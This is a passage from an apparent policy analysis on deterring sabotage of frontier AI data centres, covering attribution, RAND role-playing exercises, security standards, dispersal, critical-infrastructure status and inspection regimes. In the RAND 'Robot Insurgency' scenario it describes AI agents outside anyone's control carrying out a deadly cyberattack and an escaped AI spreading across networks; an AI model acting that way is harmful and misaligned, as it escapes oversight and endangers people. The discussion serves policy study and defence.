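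A victim that can usually identify its attacker may still fail to deter attacks if it fears escalation. In the first example above, the chance of punishment had to be above 25 per cent. Suppose the victim would identify the attacker 80 per cent of the time but respond in only 30 per cent of those cases. The chance of punishment would then be 24 per cent, which is too low to deter the attack. Identifying the attacker every time would raise it to 30 per cent, but so would continuing to identify the attacker 80 per cent of the time and responding in 37.5 per cent of those cases.

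The model of Baliga and colleagues assumes that a victim certain of the attacker's guilt would never be worse off for retaliating. That may be false between nuclear powers. If it is, even perfect attribution would not deter an attack unless the victim could commit itself to retaliate.

A victim can retaliate in secret to punish the attacker without causing a public crisis. But other potential attackers would not see the punishment and might conclude that the victim is weak. AI companies also have reasons to keep sabotage secret, such as protecting their share price, and if a company hides sabotage from its government, the government cannot respond.

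### What leaders might do, according to RAND's exercises

No government is known to have had to decide whether to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, so researchers use role-playing exercises to explore how leaders might behave. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of these exercises with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and others.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They were told that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power across the country, and that nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the scenario, they were told that AI agents outside anyone's control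 had carried it out.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If the attacker was an AI that had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

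These responses are incompatible, so a mistake would do more than harm an innocent country. If the United States mistakenly mobilised against China, it could lose the partner it needed against the real threat. Under the model, this greater harm should make the victim demand stronger evidence before it acts.

However, the players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A government might therefore act before it had the evidence that, according to the model, it should wait for. The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

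Robot Insurgency tests how people respond to an attack on their own country. Another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, comes closer to testing whether they would attack a rival's AI project. In their *Infinite Potential* report on that exercise, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants who believed the first country to develop advanced AI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

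Another RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached a similar conclusion by analysis. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the risk of a preventive attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Leaders with these beliefs expect to gain more from sabotage, so any threat of punishment deters them less. Players in Abecassis's war games often sabotaged each other covertly, which is consistent with this.

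The exercises are more useful for identifying the questions leaders would ask than for predicting their decisions. RAND presents them as a way to explore a problem whose important factors are still uncertain. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation, and a bad choice could not damage a player's career or start a war. Of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, current or former government officials filled 17 and analysts filled the other 33. One run had only one such official among its 12 players.

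Everyone in those runs also played an American official, so the results reveal little about how Chinese or Russian leaders would decide. The scenario gave players a definite culprit after a week, but real investigations can take far longer and end without agreement. An exercise in which players never learned who was responsible, or were given an answer that later proved wrong, would test more directly whether leaders can hold back while they are unsure.

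## Proposals to protect AI data centres

Protecting an AI data centre is a form of deterrence by denial, so it can discourage even an attacker who could not be identified. It can also make up for a weak threat of punishment. In the earlier example, where the victim punished 24 per cent of attacks, the attacker lost 96 on average, slightly too little to deter sabotage worth 100. If protection lowers the chance of success to 90 per cent, the sabotage is worth only 90 on average, which is less than the attacker's average loss. An attacker with 300 to gain is harder to deter, because protection would have to lower its chance of success below 32 per cent.

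Denial works less well against an attacker who benefits from the attempt itself, as the sponsor of the Starlink fires may have done. But protective measures such as spare capacity in another region also help in natural disasters. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 79 per cent of the world's main data centre markets face an acute risk from floods, wildfires, extreme wind or similar hazards.

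### Standards and specially built sites

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, consulted 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which argues that companies have too little reason to pay for protection. Suppose a measure costs $50 million and prevents expected losses of $30 million to the company and $70 million to everyone else, including through harm to national security. The measure would benefit the country as a whole, but the company would lose $20 million by paying for it.

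IAPS wants governments to develop a security standard for AI data centres that starts with today's best practice and rises in stages until it could resist attacks by a capable state. Governments could then require their suppliers to meet it, and insurers could charge lower premiums to companies that did. IAPS also wants public funding for security research, a system for sharing information about incidents, and key supply chains moved out of China. It points out that building protection in costs less than adding it later, so a standard will be less useful if it arrives after the current building boom.

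In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) and took comments on it until 25 September. Private companies do not have to follow it. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate initiative, so it does not deal with fires or drone strikes.

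*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious standard from a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. It sets out requirements for Security Level 5, a 2024 RAND report's term for protection that could plausibly defeat the most important operations of the world's most capable intelligence services. It describes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, more than three times the $300 million figure used above for Stuxnet.

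The group wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to move to this level within six months of deciding to, though it does not expect them to work at it now. Its first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. Companies would presumably bear most of the cost, though Thiergart and colleagues think they may need the government's help with vetting staff.

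RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites built to the same level for the narrower purpose of protecting finished AI models while people use them. According to RAND, proven technology is enough to build such sites today, but detailed design and prototyping have not begun. The sites would have limited outside connections and software that rarely changes, so they would suit national security and emergency services better than ordinary customers.

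The RAND design is meant to stop an adversary from stealing or altering a model, not to keep the site running. A missile could shut down such a site without the attacker learning anything about the model inside. The design also does not cover training runs, the main target of sabotage under MAIM. Thiergart and colleagues include training and continued operation among the things to protect, but say that the requirements for a building depend on whether its owner fears sabotage as well as theft.

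### Dispersal, backup power and spare equipment

The American Security Project puts more weight on recovery. It estimates that by 2030 the United States needs to invest at least $500 billion more in computing capacity than currently planned, and $2 billion more in cyber and physical defences. The $2 billion is less than 1 per cent of what Amazon plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026. Both figures are rough, and the source for the $2 billion is a commercial guide to data centre prices. The think tank does not say how government and industry should split the cost.

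Most of the money would buy spare capacity that could take over when a site fails. To still have the capacity it needs after losing *k* of its *n* equal sites, a company must build *n*/(*n* − *k*) times that capacity. With six sites, it must build 20 per cent extra to withstand the loss of one, or 100 per cent extra to withstand the loss of three. With twelve sites, withstanding the loss of three takes only 33 per cent extra. Yandex had six sites but had practised losing only one.

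Dispersal has drawbacks for AI, however, starting with the guards, staff and connections that every additional site needs. Thiergart and colleagues would also keep the systems that handle the most sensitive models inside single buildings and restrict the data that leaves them. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. A developer may therefore have to choose between making a model harder to steal and making its training harder to interrupt. Keeping saved copies of the model at a second secure site would avoid some of this conflict, because the developer could resume training there after an attack without using both sites at once.

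Commercial plans also conflict with some of these proposals. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Vogt and Kollars describe plans for campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts in Texas, Montana and Utah, several times the size of today's largest. These would concentrate a great deal of economic and military value in a few fixed places. However, 67 per cent of new American data centres are planned for rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Companies are therefore following one of MAIM's recommendations, to build away from cities, but for commercial reasons.

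In addition to backup generators, developers are increasingly building power plants beside their data centres. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), they do this to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. A site with its own plant would also keep running through a blackout like Berlin's. But the plant needs fuel and scarce turbines, and it does not protect the site itself from attack.

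Reserves of spare equipment could shorten the long waits for replacements that Harris and Harris describe. Neither the American Security Project nor CSIS proposes such a reserve, but a rough calculation suggests that companies would do better to share one than to keep their own. At the rate used earlier, a $2 billion data centre loses about $33 million for each month it stands idle, so a spare part that cut an outage from six months to one would save about $167 million. If the annual chance of needing the part is 1 per cent, having it available is worth up to $1.7 million a year to one owner, and up to $33 million a year in total to twenty owners who share it. This assumes that the part fits all their sites and that an attacker does not hit several at once.

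### Critical-infrastructure status in the United States

A 2001 American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognises 16 sectors, each with a federal agency in charge. AI data centres fall under several of them, so no single agency is responsible for coordinating the response to an attack. The American Security Project wants the largest AI data centres to become a 17th sector. President Trump could do this by amending a 2024 memorandum, which would be much quicker than any measure that requires construction.

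ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further. ARI would include AI models, specialised chips and the services that deliver AI to customers, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the lead. It applies four tests that CISA has proposed for a new sector:

- Its parts provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
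- Disrupting it would do debilitating harm.
- Existing rules do not manage its risks adequately.
- It would benefit from the coordination that the status brings.

A sector designated as critical infrastructure gets free help from the government, including threat intelligence and support after an attack, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. But *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA has lost about a third of its staff under Trump and reduced its help to infrastructure operators. The White House also left CISA out of its AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Unless CISA gets more staff, adding AI as a 17th sector would probably mostly spread the same help across more operators.

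Support for the idea is nevertheless growing. At a congressional hearing in April 2026, Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, recommended critical infrastructure status for data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label*. Two former officials told CyberScoop that they expect the leading AI models or companies to get it eventually. One of them, Matt Hayden, also predicted a struggle between departments over who would be in charge, as happened when the space industry asked for a sector of its own.

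AI companies may not need a new critical infrastructure sector, because CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing ones. This power comes from ANCHOR-CI, a programme for working with infrastructure operators that the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026. It replaces arrangements that the administration scrapped in 2025, a decision that drew a backlash from experts and operators, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026). CISA is also shifting its focus from broad sectors to the assets an enemy would most want to attack, according to GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. That approach could cover a large AI campus without a long debate over what counts as the AI sector.

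Britain announced in 2024 that data centres would join energy and water as critical national infrastructure, the first addition to the category in almost a decade, according to BetaNews' *UK government announces new plans to protect data centers*.

### Intelligence and military support

Companies can hire guards and analysts, but they can't intercept a foreign government's messages or shoot down its missiles. In a CSIS article, Emily Harding writes that technology companies find the intelligence they get from the US government thin, inconsistent or late, and recommends giving these companies priority. Lithuania's warning before the arson attempt in Vilnius shows how much a cheap, timely message can achieve. Companies also have to share information with the government. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not report a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the intruder had no link to a foreign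 government, which intelligence agencies might have been better placed to judge.

Harding mainly recommends deterrence by punishment. The United States would announce that it regards an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, without naming the companies. It would answer the first test of this policy "with decisive force". This could work against an attacker like Iran, which did not hide its strikes on Amazon. If the first test were a fire of uncertain origin, the government would have to either risk punishing the wrong country or hold back and show that its threat was weaker than it sounded.

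Vogt and Kollars call data centres "key terrain" that commanders must plan to defend in war, but they do not propose or price particular defences. Air defence for every large site would be expensive, and the armed forces would have to take the equipment from elsewhere. Brookings says that reinforced buildings and air defences may still fail against a sustained attack, and that no promise from a host government can guarantee a site's safety. Choosing a safer country may protect an overseas project better than any of these measures. Brookings plans to publish a framework for making that choice by about May 2027.

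| Plan | Main danger | Who would pay | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Theft and sabotage by states | Governments for research, companies for most protection | In stages |
| Thiergart and colleagues | The strongest foreign intelligence services | Mostly companies | Ready by 2028 or 2029 |
| RAND | Theft or alteration of finished models | Not settled | Design still to start |
| American Security Project | Power failures, cyberattacks and physical attacks | Government and industry, in unknown shares | By 2030 |
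| CSIS | Attacks on American companies | Taxpayers | A policy could start at once |
| Modern War Institute | Attacks in wartime | The armed forces | No timetable |

By December 2026, governments and companies had adopted only the easier measures. ANCHOR-CI exists, and some operators have reviewed their security and continuity plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, which uses advanced AI to find software flaws and passes information about threats and repairs to public and private defenders (S&P Global, 2026). The NIST guidance and the Security Level 5 standard are still drafts. The 17th sector, RAND's secure sites, Harding's threat of retaliation and the extra $502 billion remain proposals.

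Meanwhile, some older legal protections have become less certain. A law that shielded companies from liability when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed in September 2025, and Congress extended it only until 30 September 2026. In June, *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a law on the security of the government's own data centres was about to lapse, with no replacement expected.

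### Building underground

An underground data centre would offer the most protection against missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it would not be worth the delay and expense. They estimate that it would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the total cost of a leading AI project to several hundred billion dollars. The largest ordinary campuses take nearly two years to build, so an underground equivalent might take six to ten years. Hendrycks and colleagues do not show how they reached their estimates, and nobody has built an underground site of this size to confirm them.

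The delay may matter more than the money. If computing capacity doubles every year, as in the earlier example, everyone else's capacity grows 16-fold during a four-year delay. The owner could not easily catch up by adding chips, because an underground site would be extremely difficult to enlarge. Rivals could also sabotage the project during construction, recruit an insider or threaten something else the state values.

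An underground site makes more sense for a small amount of essential computing than for a whole AI project. A government could keep copies of its most important models there, along with enough chips to run them in an emergency. Putting a whole project underground would cost several hundred billion dollars. The government could instead spend that money on much of the spare capacity the American Security Project wants, which would be useful every day and not only after a missile strike.

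### Whether protection looks like a bid for dominance

Supporters of resilience, such as Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, think that AI projects able to survive an attack make conflict less likely, because a rival gains little by striking them. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that fortifying AI projects makes conflict more likely. They compare it to building defences against nuclear missiles, which could have protected a superpower from retaliation and so tempted it to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying AI projects.

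Supporters of a ban on fortification consider it prohibitively expensive, but they argue that even a rumour of it could frighten a rival into acting. The Gladstone report, by Harris and Harris, calls for a secure new data centre for superintelligence as part of a campaign to disrupt similar projects abroad. If the United States followed the report, a rival would have some reason for alarm, since it would find it hard to see such protection as purely defensive.

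The Security Level 5 standard could raise the same fear without any such campaign. Its main intended user is a company close to fully automating AI research, which is almost exactly where Hendrycks and Khoja would draw MAIM's red line. If a company suddenly activated its highest level of security, a foreign intelligence service might conclude that a recursion was about to begin. Companies could reduce this danger by raising security gradually and well before they need it.

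Both sides of the dispute can be right at different times. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a project is a bid for dominance, and expects to know for certain in a year. Stopping a real bid is worth 1,000 to the rival, and stopping a harmless project is worth nothing. The drawbacks of an attack, including the likely retaliation, amount to 200 on the same scale, and the attack has an 80 per cent chance of success.

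For the rival, attacking now is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 1,000 − 200, or 40. Waiting is worth 0.3 × (800 − 200), or 180, because the rival will then attack only if the bid is real, so it waits. But suppose the project's owner starts building fortifications that will cut the chance of success to 15 per cent within the year. Attacking the finished site would gain at most 150 and cost 200, so waiting is worth nothing and the rival does better to attack at once.

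In this example the fortifications encourage an attack during construction but prevent one once they are complete. Underground sites are the most dangerous in this respect because rivals could watch the work for years. Storing copies of a model elsewhere or improving software security takes less time and is harder to see. These measures also obviously help against theft and accidents, so they should cause less alarm. A treaty against them would be almost impossible to verify. If states agree to limit protection, they should limit bunkers and air defences but not ordinary security.

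Spare capacity is harder to classify as defensive, because a data centre kept ready to replace a damaged one can also train a more powerful model. A rival may therefore see $500 billion spent on resilience as an arms build-up.

### Inspection and verified limits

A state could also reduce the danger by showing its rival that a project is not a bid for dominance. In the example, the rival attacks during construction only if it thinks such a bid is more than 25 per cent likely. Suppose inspectors would clear 95 per cent of harmless projects but would also mistakenly clear 20 per cent of real bids. If they cleared this project, the rival's estimate should fall from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent, too low for it to attack. Inspections can therefore be useful even if they miss one real bid in five.

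Human inspectors might also learn secrets or find out how to attack the site. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting instead, though they call the idea speculative. Such a system would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project kept to the agreed limits. Its owner could then erase the system and anything it had learned. Both governments would have to trust the system and its chips, and the disputes over Chinese transformers and Nvidia's H20 show how little they trust each other's equipment. They might have to build and test the system together.

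Hendrycks and his co-authors also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states together stop a project that broke the rules. This would give states a response less drastic than bombing. A project's owner would accept such a switch only if no single rival could use it, and the switch would attract hackers.

Limits and inspections would protect data centres by removing a rival's reason to attack, which physical defences cannot do. Data centres would still need physical defences, because armies at war and domestic extremists attack for other reasons. As of December 2026, such inspections between rival states remain a proposal.
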